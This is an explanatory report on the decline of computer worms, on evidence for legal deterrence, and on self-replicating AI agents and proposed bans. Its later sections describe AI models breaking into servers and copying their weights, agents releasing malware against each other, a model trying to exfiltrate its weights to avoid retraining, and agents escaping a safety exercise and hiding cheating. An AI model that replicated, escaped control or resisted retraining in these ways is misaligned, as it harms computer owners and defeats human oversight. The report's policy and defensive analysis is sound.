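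If hardening caused the decline, worms should have vanished first from computers with the new defences and survived on the others. Network worms followed this pattern. Blaster almost disappeared from machines with Windows XP Service Pack 2, while Zotob spread on Windows 2000 and Conficker on unpatched PCs. Large worms returned in 2017, when attackers obtained exploits that worked on most Windows machines. But nine of the 13 early worms spread mainly by email, and a firewall does not stop a message that the user opens. Halstead and Righetti credit spam filters for the decline of email worms, but the filters' effect on worms is poorly documented.

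Writing malware also became more work. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates by Calleja and colleagues (2018) that the average program took about one person-month to write in 2000 and ten in 2018. ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks, Sasser two person-months and Mydoom eight. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya needed at least a person-year of state-level skill. If effort was the obstacle, hobbyists should have dropped out first, and they did. Criminal groups released Storm and Conficker, and states released WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017. But effort is not fully separate from defences and profit, because better defences make it necessary to write more elaborate malware, and criminals who expect to earn money can put in the extra work.

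A move towards profit would explain why attackers began to avoid attention. *The Economics of Computer Hacking* distinguishes hackers who want fame from those who want money, and only the first group gains from a spectacular outbreak. Halstead and Righetti see a clear financial motive in one of the 13 early worms, Mimail, but in three of the four later ones. Rustock infected about a million computers without copying itself. Worms are also poorly suited to extortion, because the attacker has to deal with thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones. But profit does not explain why the hackers who wanted fame stopped, since a hidden botnet would not have made them famous.

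If fear of prosecution deterred attackers, worms should have declined after the arrests of 2004 and 2005, and attackers should have been wary of police who could reach them. Both happened, but Service Pack 2 came out in the same year as the first arrests, so it may also explain the decline. The BlackMatter ransomware group avoided certain sectors to limit the risk of repercussions, and Hui, Kim and Wang (2017), in *Cybercrime deterrence and international legislation*, quote a hacker forum member who advised, "Never hack without knowing the laws". The think tank Third Way, in *To Catch a Hacker*, puts the likelihood of punishment for malicious hacking close to zero. People who wrote famous worms had more reason to worry, because their likelihood of punishment was closer to one in three.

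Worms left PCs but came back where defences were weak, on cameras with factory-set passwords and in npm. Hardening explains this shift much better than fear of prosecution, which should have reduced worms on every kind of device, because the law protects a camera as much as a PC. Fear may have deterred some people, but Mirai's authors were young men in the United States and the suspects in the TeamPCP case are young men in Australia, all within reach of local police.

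### What enforcement did to other attacks

Seventeen worms are too few for a statistical test of deterrence, so economists have studied attacks that happen every day. *The Deterrent Effect of Enforcement Against Computer Hackers* (Png and Wang, 2007) uses 49 news reports of action against hackers, such as arrests and prison sentences, in eight countries between 2004 and 2006. Png and Wang predicted the number of attacks from each country using its unemployment rate and the number of newly published software flaws. In the 15 days of data around each report, the actual number was on average 36% lower than predicted. The effect ranged from 10% in the United States to 85% in Spain. With another seven days of data, the effect shrank substantially in five of the eight countries.

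Later work weakened this result. *Driving Cybersecurity Policy Insights from Information on the Internet* (Wang, Miller and Deng, 2020) describes a 2008 study by Png and others that found only limited evidence of deterrence within a country. The study also found that attacks from abroad increased when the United States enforced its laws more strictly.

If attackers move elsewhere, countries need to act together. Wang and Kim (2009), in *Cyber Attacks*, examined 62 countries from 2003 to 2007 and found that signing the Budapest Convention was associated with 16% to 25% fewer attacks from the signing country. This is weak evidence, because the data record where the attacking computers were, not who controlled them. Ratification, the step that binds a country, had no statistically significant effect, which Wang and Kim attribute partly to having fewer observations.

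Hui and colleagues had better data. They studied denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it stops responding. Attackers often forge the return address on this traffic, so the victim's computer replies to random addresses, and some of the replies reach a network telescope. Hui and colleagues used these replies to count victims in 106 countries on 177 days between 2004 and 2008. Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8%. A summary from HKUST (2017), Hui's university in Hong Kong, reports a reduction of up to 68.7% in countries that enforced it without reservations. Countries that opted out of parts of the international cooperation saw no similar effect.

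This is the best evidence that cybercrime law deters anyone, and the difference between full and partial members fits the theory, since cooperation makes it easier to trace an attacker. But countries choose when to join, and those that join may be improving their security in other ways. Hui and colleagues also found that some attacks moved to countries outside the convention, which can inflate the estimate. Suppose a member and a non-member each suffer 100 attacks, and ten move from the member to the non-member. The gap between them is now 20, although the total has not changed.

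Wang and colleagues report that new member countries had fewer victims, but that attacks became more severe, with higher peak traffic aimed at each victim. One explanation is that someone who already risks prison for a small attack has little more to lose from a large one.

### Action against attack-for-hire sites

Other researchers have measured what happened after particular police operations against booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues counted attacks using decoy computers that booters used to bounce traffic at their victims. They modelled the weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for long-term growth and seasonal variation, and looked for drops below the expected level. In *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), Vu, Kristoff and colleagues used similar methods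 and more data to study a larger campaign, which is covered in the last two rows of the table.

| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| A British court sentences a man over the vDOS booter, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the Webstresser booter and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
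| A court sentences one of Mirai's authors, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 49 domains, and American and British police arrest suspects, December 2022 | −20% to −40% | At most about 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more domains, May 2023 | No clear change | None |

Collier and colleagues identified the drops before matching them to events, so some matches may be coincidences. The largest drop followed a sentence of six months' home confinement. A 24-month sentence for the operator of another booter, Titaniumstresser, had no matching drop. If these court cases deterred anyone, the length of the sentence made no visible difference.

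The effect also varied by country. After police took down Webstresser, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but did not change significantly in Russia. They more than doubled in the Netherlands, probably in revenge for Dutch police leading the operation.

An advertising campaign did about as well as the raids. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google adverts warning people who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while those on American targets kept rising. According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, and the effect vanished soon after the campaign ended.

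The 2022 operation took half of all working booters offline. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, but the new addresses attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors. Twenty-three of the 48 booters never returned, and two operators openly gave up. Even the short fall in attacks may be partly seasonal, since attacks often drop around Christmas. The researchers' blog post *Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) argues that police probably cannot eliminate booters but can keep pushing them back, and that it would be a success if only committed criminals still used them.

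### How far these results apply to worms

Many booter customers are teenagers and gamers, and many wrongly believe the attacks are legal. They resemble the young worm writers of the early 2000s, so warnings might work on similar people today. Operators of botnets such as Mirai, like those of booters, need servers and often paying customers.

In other ways booters are an easier target than worms. Collier and colleagues say in their conference slides that it is unusual for interventions to work, and they recommend targeting the people who manage the servers, which is a tedious, low-status job. A worm like Slammer needs no maintenance after its release. Wang, who co-wrote the study of the Budapest Convention, told Sim, a writer for Singapore Management University, that legislation seems less effective against hackers who capture computers to launch larger attacks. Worm authors capture computers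 in this way to build botnets.

Partial deterrence also helps less against worms, because one release is enough for a global outbreak. If the law had prevented a further 30% of the early costly worms, roughly the fall that followed the FBI's 2018 action against booters, there would still have been 1.5 a year, down from 2.2. If these worms arrived at random, the chance of at least one in a given year would have fallen only from 89% to 78%.

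Driving attackers to countries outside the convention does not protect its members either, because a worm released there can still infect computers in every member country. The effects in the table lasted weeks, and a worm author can wait until the publicity has passed.

An 11.8% fall would have meant about one fewer costly worm every four years, which is too small a change to detect in the record of worms.

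### The worms that nobody released

The number of worms that appear depends on two things that nobody has measured:

worms released = people who would release one without the law × (1 − share deterred)

A count of 13 worms does not show how many people the law deterred. The count would be the same if 13 people wanted to release a worm and the law stopped none of them, if 130 wanted to and it stopped 90%, or if 13,000 wanted to and it stopped 99.9%. Asking convicted worm authors does not help, because they are all people the law failed to deter.

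Most identified worm authors lived in countries with laws against computer crime, but those countries also had more programmers and more police who could identify worm authors. Where the authors lived therefore doesn't settle whether the laws reduced worms.

Patching has the same problem in a milder form. When nearly everyone installs a patch in time, there is no outbreak to record, so famous worms are mostly cases where patching failed as well. But researchers can compare patched and unpatched computers during the same outbreak, whereas they cannot compare malware writers who feared prison with otherwise identical ones who did not. The evidence for patching is therefore much better than the evidence for deterrence, though this alone does not prove that patching prevented more worms.

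The law was not enough to prevent worms, since 13 costly ones appeared in six years while it was in force. But at least some attackers respond to the law, since some take care to avoid victims in their own countries, and denial-of-service attacks fell under the Budapest Convention. The evidence cannot show whether the law deterred a few potential worm authors or most of them, or whether the arrests of 2004 and 2005 contributed to the decline in worms.

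The leak of EternalBlue is a partial test of how many people were holding back from releasing destructive worms. From April 2017 anyone could download the exploit, which is the hardest part of such a worm to make, and many computers still lacked the patch. Yet states released the two worms that did the most damage, and the privately written EternalRocks destroyed nothing. Others did release altered copies of WannaCry, but by then many owners had patched their machines. If large numbers of hobbyists had been willing to destroy data and lacked only an exploit, more of them would probably have tried. Fear of prison may have stopped some, but so may conscience, a lack of skill or less conspicuous crime that paid better.

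## How AI systems that copy themselves differ from earlier worms

AI models can now do much of the skilled work that once kept most people from writing a worm. Several teams have tested this with AI agents, models connected to software that lets them run commands on a computer. To make a working copy, an agent has to transfer a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and start the model on the new machine. The companies behind Claude and GPT keep those models' weights on their own servers, but anyone can download and run an open-weight model.

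### The experiments

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first cases of AI systems copying themselves. They told two open-weight models to do so, and one succeeded in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. In a second study three months later, 11 of 32 AI systems copied themselves. In both studies, the models already had access to the machine where the copy would run, so they did not have to break into it.

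*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, reports tests in which AI models also had to break into the server where they installed a copy. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke in and installed a working model in 2 of 36 attempts (6%). Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%), not counting four attempts in which it refused. Both installed Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen because they had no access to their own weights.

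The improvement came entirely from better copying. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 attempts, but it usually failed to transfer the model or get it running. The break-in was too easy to show whether the newer model was a better hacker.

A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 attempts, not counting refusals. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction.

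The experiment in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real outbreak. The team, based mainly at the University of Toronto, released a worm on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The worm used an open-weight model that fits on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models. In 15 seven-day trials, the worm on average found 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4.

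Only five of the 33 machines were treated as having a GPU, and copies on the others sent their model queries elsewhere. But in the main trials, every copy used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so a real worm might have spread more slowly. In a separate test, the worm set up its model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

Only 44% of the worm's attempts to take control of a machine succeeded, mostly because the model made mistakes in the attack code. But when one copy failed, another could try the same machine later. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 1 − 0.56^5, or about 94%. In practice, some machines were much harder to take over than others, and the worm never gained control of about ten of the 33 during the week.

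Zhou and Freeman's *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026) is a study for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The researchers connected 15 Android TV boxes, home devices that cost about $55 each, and ran a model with 26 billion parameters across them. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, where a token is a piece of text slightly shorter than a word on average. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that the researchers set this up by hand.

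In another test, an AI agent using the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 tried to install a smaller model on eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the researchers treat this result as an upper bound because the devices accepted connections without a password. It also quotes their conclusion: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

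| Team | Did the researchers plant the weaknesses? | Did they tell the model to replicate? | What did the model install? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University | No break-in needed | Yes, in the main tests | Itself |
| Palisade Research | Yes, one easy flaw per server | Yes | Itself if open-weight; Qwen if Claude or GPT |
| University of Toronto and others | Yes, at least one per machine | Yes, they built it to spread | Itself |
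| Anthropic | Yes, they left the devices without a password | Yes | A smaller model |

The experiments show that models can carry out all the steps, but not how many real computers they could infect. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought even moderate monitoring could make the results look far less frightening. The servers in Palisade's tests had no such monitoring, and the Toronto network had no active defences either. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* contrasts O'Reilly's view with that of Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, who fears that soon nobody will be able to shut down a rogue AI.

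### Point by point

| | Earlier worms | AI worms in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | The author chose the methods in advance | The model works out an attack for each machine |
| Speed | Slammer reached over 90% of vulnerable machines in ten minutes | 30 to 60 minutes per copy in Palisade's tests; about five days to reach half of the Toronto network |
| Size of a copy | 404 bytes for Slammer | About 119 GB for the largest Qwen model tested |
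| Hardware | Any computer with the flawed software | At least one powerful GPU, or many small devices working together |
| Provider that can cut access | None | None for an open-weight model; the AI company for a closed one |
| Clues to the author | Nicknames, servers and talkative friends | Untested |

### Can patching stop an AI worm?

Owners could stop a traditional worm by patching the flaw it used. Guan and colleagues write that this would not stop their worm, because it can switch to another weakness. They are right about a single patch, but a fully updated and carefully configured machine would probably have resisted the worm. It used no unknown flaws and relied instead on bad settings, reused passwords and published flaws that the machines' owners could have patched.

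What changes is how thorough owners have to be. Take a traditional worm that uses one flaw, which owners have fixed on 95% of machines. It can infect the other 5%. Now take an AI worm that can use any of ten weaknesses, each of which owners have fixed on 95% of machines. If the weaknesses occur independently, the share of machines with at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

Fixing one weakness everywhere would reduce the share of vulnerable machines only from 40% to 37%. To bring it back down to 5%, owners would have to fix each weakness on about 99.5% of machines. The real share would probably be lower than 40%, because neglected machines tend to have several weaknesses, which leaves more of the other machines with none.

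Owners may also have less time to install patches. Three of the machines in the Toronto experiment had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training. The worm could look up published information about these flaws, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, that information included instructions for an exploit, so the model did not have to invent the attack. But it still automated work that took human attackers days or weeks before earlier outbreaks. A company that waits two weeks to install patches would be exposed to such a worm for most of that time.

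Defenders can use the same abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, a model that could build complex exploits by itself. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But someone still has to write and install the patches. Five months after the defenders got access, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had similarly strong abilities. Simple tricks got around its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests.

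Using AI to find software flaws will help most where a vendor can update machines automatically, as Microsoft does with Windows. It will do little for a cheap TV box whose manufacturer never releases an update.

### How much time defenders have

AI worms have so far been slow because the model has to think about each target. Guan and colleagues report that a single target took hundreds of requests to the model. If breaking into a device took 300 requests, with 500 tokens in each answer, the 15 TV boxes would need

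300 × 500 / 0.39 ≈ 385,000 seconds

or about four and a half days. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a worm on home devices to take days to double in number.

A worm that doubles every three days would need about seven weeks to spread from one device to 75,000, the number Slammer infected within minutes. Under the spread model used earlier for Code Red and Slammer, the outbreak would die out if owners cleaned infected devices within 4.3 days on average, whereas Slammer's limit was a matter of seconds.

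Few owners are likely to meet even the longer limit. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion, and the owner of a TV box might never notice one. The delay would mainly help internet providers and security companies, which could identify the worm before it had spread far. Guan and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as hardware gets faster and models more efficient.

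### Filtering a very large worm

Network operators blocked Slammer's traffic by closing one port, and GitHub blocked uploads that contained known parts of Shai-Hulud. Such filters need a fixed pattern to look for, but an AI worm can attack each machine differently.

An AI system that copies its own model has to send far more data than earlier worms did. A copy of the largest Qwen model that Palisade tested is about 300 million times the size of Slammer's packet and would take 13 hours to send over a home connection with an upload speed of 20 megabits a second. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expect transfers this large to attract attention on a monitored company network.

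Air and colleagues are less confident, because companies that work with AI routinely move files of this size, and the agents in their study did not always use the same transfer method. Smaller models are also easier to miss. A compressed model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 GB, which the same home connection could send in 27 minutes.

Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of copying them from the infected machine. This hides the transfer among ordinary downloads. Defenders can block that download, but only until the worm finds the same file elsewhere.

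In the Toronto design, copies on weaker machines carried no model, so they had to keep contacting a machine with a GPU. The worm also reused passwords in a regular pattern that monitoring tools could recognise. The researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, but a criminal would probably add one.

### Segmentation and takedowns

Segmentation should work better than filtering because it does not depend on recognising the attack. Guan and colleagues call their flat test network a worst case and say that even basic segmentation would have limited the worm substantially. Segmentation would also have separated many copies from the GPU machines they relied on. But the worm collected passwords and shared them between copies, so each part of the network would need its own administrator accounts, as with NotPetya.

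An AI worm would be harder to take down than earlier worms because it could keep finding new attacks after its author had lost control of it, whereas Slammer could only repeat one. Zhou and Freeman warn that a worm on home devices would have no central point to shut off, but this was also true of Slammer, and Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat "less novel than it seems".

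Guan and colleagues go too far in claiming that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not stop their worm. If defenders disconnected every machine running the model, the remaining copies could no longer plan an attack. Powerful GPUs are fairly rare, so this would be easier than cleaning every infected machine, but defenders would have to find all the machines running the model and keep the worm from capturing more.

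The need for GPUs also limits how far such a worm can spread. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is finding GPU servers that are both reachable and vulnerable. Home devices are plentiful but weak. A botnet called Kimwolf once controlled more than two million of them, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. Zhou and Freeman estimate, as reported by 华尔街见闻, that this many devices could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, but that the copies together would produce only as much output as about 40 high-end GPUs.

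An AI worm could avoid carrying a large model file and needing a GPU by using a company's model over the Internet. *personality self replicators* describes agents defined by text files of about 50 KB, which are as easy to copy as an earlier worm. The AI company could stop these copies by closing their accounts, unless they switched to an open-weight model. An AI worm therefore has to either carry a large file or depend on a model running elsewhere, at least until capable models become much smaller.

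### Tracing the author

None of these experiments measured how easily investigators could identify the person who released an AI worm. A worm that used a company's model would leave account and payment records, though criminals often use stolen accounts. A worm that used an open-weight model would leave fewer clues, because many people download the same weights, and attack code written by a model may not contain its user's nickname or reflect their coding habits.

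An AI worm's instructions are a likely clue to who wrote them. In Palisade's demonstration, each copy passed the original instructions on to the next, and the text might reveal its author's language or aims. An author who knew this could have a model write the instructions to make identification harder.

### Attacks and copying that nobody intended

Every worm in the earlier sections had an author who chose to release it, even if he misjudged how far it would spread. AI agents have now written self-replicating malware without being told to. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three copies of the same model had to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* reports that nobody told the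 agents about each other. When their work conflicted, they disabled each other's accounts, stopped each other's programs and, within four hours, released malware that copied itself.

The researchers created the conflict on purpose but modelled it on behaviour Anthropic had already seen in ordinary use. The malware was a conventional program, so the agents were not copying their own weights.

AI agents also attacked outside systems during security tests in 2026. In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed that summer, its models treated their environment as a simulation, but a setup error had connected them to the Internet, and they broke into real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. The testers had asked for attacks on other targets.

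Evidence that models copy themselves without being told to is weaker. Air and colleagues review one study in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when their work came under pressure and they had access to a group of servers. In another study, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to obey harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, versus 0.5% without that training. Both studies put the models in situations that encouraged copying. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although models' success rate on replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years.

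## Enforcing a ban on replicating AI against criminals and states

In March 2024, nine months before researchers first reported AI models copying themselves, a group of Chinese and Western scientists called for a ban at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. The first "red line" in their statement is that no AI system should "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell, also wanted governments to register the largest training runs.

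The statement has no legal force. A law with the same wording would be hard to apply because it would not specify whose approval counts. A criminal who tells a model to spread has approved the copying, so only the words "and assistance" would forbid it. A statute could avoid this problem by requiring permission from the owner of every computer that runs a copy.

### What the proposals would forbid

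Two American bills mention replication by name, mainly so that the government can study it. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from Rep. Sherman's office, describes a federal research programme to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication and prevent it. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, would set up federal testing of advanced AI, and its text on Congress.wiki includes self-replication among the behaviours that officials would have to report to Congress. Developers who broke its rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025 and has not been debated on the floor.

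The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would go much further. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human abilities in most areas or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also ban any system with one of six "precursor characteristics", which the bill defines as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) lists two: the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three more: helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

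Replication is not one of these five. An AI worm that breaks into computers would still have the hacking trait, and a court might decide that replication "could lead to" superintelligence. The Act less clearly covers a model that can only copy itself onto a machine it already has access to, as in the Fudan experiments.

In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose up to 20 years in prison for individuals, which they compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. The ban covers developing, using, possessing or funding a forbidden system, and Reason notes that a reckless violation would be enough for a criminal penalty. The bill has little chance in the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders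 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Proposals elsewhere also concentrate on superintelligence. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI, a campaign group. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills like this one rarely become law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, mainly by limiting training runs and monitoring AI chips. In China, a standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 lists self-replication among the ways AI might escape human control, but the framework is voluntary.

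### Building a replicator and releasing one

The law already covers most releases. Someone who releases an AI system that breaks into computers and damages them commits the same offence as the author of a conventional worm. A new ban on release would therefore matter mainly for systems that spread without breaking in, for instance by renting servers. Spreading this way may be legal today if somebody pays the bills and the model's licence allows it.

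A ban on building a replicator could prevent harm earlier, but it would have to define the forbidden ability. Copying a model takes only ordinary system administration, and companies already sell AI agents that do this work. Any such agent that can read its own weights can probably replicate, so a ban on the ability would cover many useful products.

The magazine Reason makes a similar objection to the Sanders and Casar bill. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research, so the bill would outlaw models already in use. Supporters who want to stop the industry until it is safer might accept that result. But the bill is a poor model for a narrow rule against replication, because it would also stop a great deal of AI development unrelated to copying.

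Regulators could instead control the conditions that make replication possible. They could require a company to keep its models from reading their own weights, to test whether the models try to copy themselves, and to report the results. These rules would suit a company that keeps its weights on its own servers, but they would not stop an open-weight model from replicating, because its users can give it access to its own files.

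### Four actors

Deterring someone from building or releasing a replicator requires the same conditions as deterring a worm author, but how far those conditions hold varies greatly among the people and organisations that might do it.

| Actor | Can investigators identify it? | Can a court reach it? | Would it foresee the harm? | Most useful instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | Yes | Yes, in its own country | Only partly, because accidents are the main danger | Licences, inspections, shutdown orders |
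| Hobbyist with an open-weight model | Sometimes, especially if careless | Usually, if the local police cooperate | Often not | Limits on releasing weights, warnings |
| Criminal group in a safe haven | Often, after months or years | Only if members travel | Partly | Server seizures, checks on cloud customers, sanctions |
| State agency | Often, with much less certainty about individuals | No | Partly | Treaties, fear of harming its own side |

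Deterrence should work best on frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, because the government knows where they are and their managers have money, careers and a business to lose. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill that would require any company that builds or sells advanced AI to hold a charter, in effect a licence. Companies would have to pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new AI department had written its rules.

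A company could hardly hide a training run of that size. If one modern AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would need:

10²⁵ / (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

Ten thousand such chips use roughly as much electricity as a small town. But the threshold does not fit replication well. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters and each token of text. A developer could therefore train a model with 27 billion parameters on this many tokens before reaching the threshold:

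10²⁵ / (6 × 27 × 10⁹) ≈ 62 trillion

Alibaba said it trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. A later Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in Palisade's tests, so a system that can already replicate may well fall below the limit. The separate ban on precursor traits would then have to cover that system.

A hobbyist may not know about the law or may misjudge how far the copies will spread, as Robert Morris and Onel de Guzman did with their worms. A ban on possessing certain models would be almost impossible to enforce against someone running one at home, because the police would have no reason to look until something went wrong. Legislators can more easily regulate the company that publishes the weights. S. 2938 counts open-source release as deployment, so its daily fine could apply to the publisher.

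Cloud companies could also verify the identity of customers who rent powerful GPUs, as the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for foreign customers. This would not affect hobbyists who own suitable GPUs. Warnings might deter some of them, since British adverts about attack-for-hire sites seem to have worked while they ran.

A criminal group in a safe haven can ignore the threat of prison as long as its members stay there, but its equipment is easier to reach. An AI worm needs GPUs, and many of the best are in data centres in countries that enforce court orders. Police could seize or disconnect servers there without arresting anyone, as they did with the Rustock botnet. Customer checks would make it harder to rent replacements, although criminals could use stolen accounts or captured machines. Sanctions could make it more expensive for the group to receive money, as they did for Evil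 Corp.

The host government might also have its own reason to act. Russian ransomware groups avoid trouble by sparing Russian computers. Ordinary malware is easy to program this way, but a group that released an AI worm might be less sure that every copy would obey. If copies infected Russian hospitals, the group could lose its protection, and that risk might deter it more than an American indictment.

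State agencies are the hardest actors to deter with criminal law. Their own country's law usually exempts authorised operations, and other countries cannot make them hand over their officers. Sanctions did not stop the groups behind WannaCry and NotPetya from attacking again. Fear that a replicating AI would infect their own country may restrain agencies better, but they could reduce that risk by keeping the model weights on servers they control.

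A treaty could bind states themselves, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but someone would have to verify that they complied. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they would have much more trouble finding an experiment with an existing open-weight model, since the Toronto team needed only a small simulated network and a pool of GPUs. Political agreement would also be difficult. Roll Call reported that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

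### The case for a ban, and the replies

Only a small number of companies can train a frontier model, so a government can inspect them in advance instead of having to catch an unknown author afterwards. Lawmakers never had this advantage with conventional worms, because a student with a cheap computer could write one like Sasser. The main objection is that the advantage disappears when a developer publishes the weights, because many people then have copies and no court order can delete them all. The experiments in which models copied themselves mostly used open-weight models from Chinese companies, which an American licensing law would not directly control.

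Limits on release could still keep the next, more capable model from spreading. Models already available would remain dangerous, but defenders could study them while the stronger one stayed on its developer's servers. How much this helps depends on how quickly other developers catch up. The open-weight GLM-5.3 seems to have caught up with Mythos Preview within about five months, so a limit that only one country adopts may give defenders little more time than that. Sanders and Casar propose export controls and international agreements to extend the ban abroad. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

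A statute can also be useful without deterring anyone, because it can authorise shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to build the technical means to do so. The botnet cases support this approach, since courts helped most when they ordered a registry or hosting company to act.

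But the government can have such a power without making replication a crime. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of the bill's sponsors, the Commerce Department had already used export-control powers to restrict access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of their hacking abilities. A shutdown order also works only while a company controls the computers running the model.

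Critics can also object that an AI may start replicating without anyone intending it to. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to their assignment, and they tried to hide their cheating. The agents told one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. The attack did not require anyone at OpenAI to intend it. A model could copy itself out of a test in the same way, and a penalty for deliberate release would then not apply.

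Legislators could respond by punishing the company for poor containment. It chose to run the test and could have isolated the network, so it had control over the risk even if no employee wanted the result. That control is also the best argument for punishing recklessness, which Reason criticizes the Sanders and Casar bill for doing. A broad recklessness offence could frighten safety researchers away from testing dangerous models. Fining the company for breaking specific containment rules would deter fewer of them than imprisoning staff, and a breach would be easier to prove than recklessness.

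An exemption for states is a harder problem because replicators built by an intelligence agency can leak, as the NSA's exploits did before WannaCry. Legislators could require the agency to follow the same containment rules as a company, but outsiders would have trouble checking whether it did. A complete ban on state replicators would prevent such leaks from countries that obeyed it, but others might keep building them in secret.

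The ITIF (2026), a technology think tank that opposes the Sanders and Casar bill, argues that banning advances in AI would deprive patients of medical breakthroughs and families of lower prices. This is a serious objection to stopping AI development, but it has little force against a ban on copying a model onto other people's computers without permission, because few legitimate businesses need to do that.

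### What the forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti's report for GovAI, an AI policy research institute, contains the most detailed forecasts of how much damage AI could add. Working with the Forecasting Research Institute, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had only 17 to 21 respondents. Respondents estimated the risk from worms that destroy or encrypt data, such as NotPetya, if AI helped people write them. The survey did not cover AI systems that copy their own weights, so its figures apply to replicating AI only indirectly.

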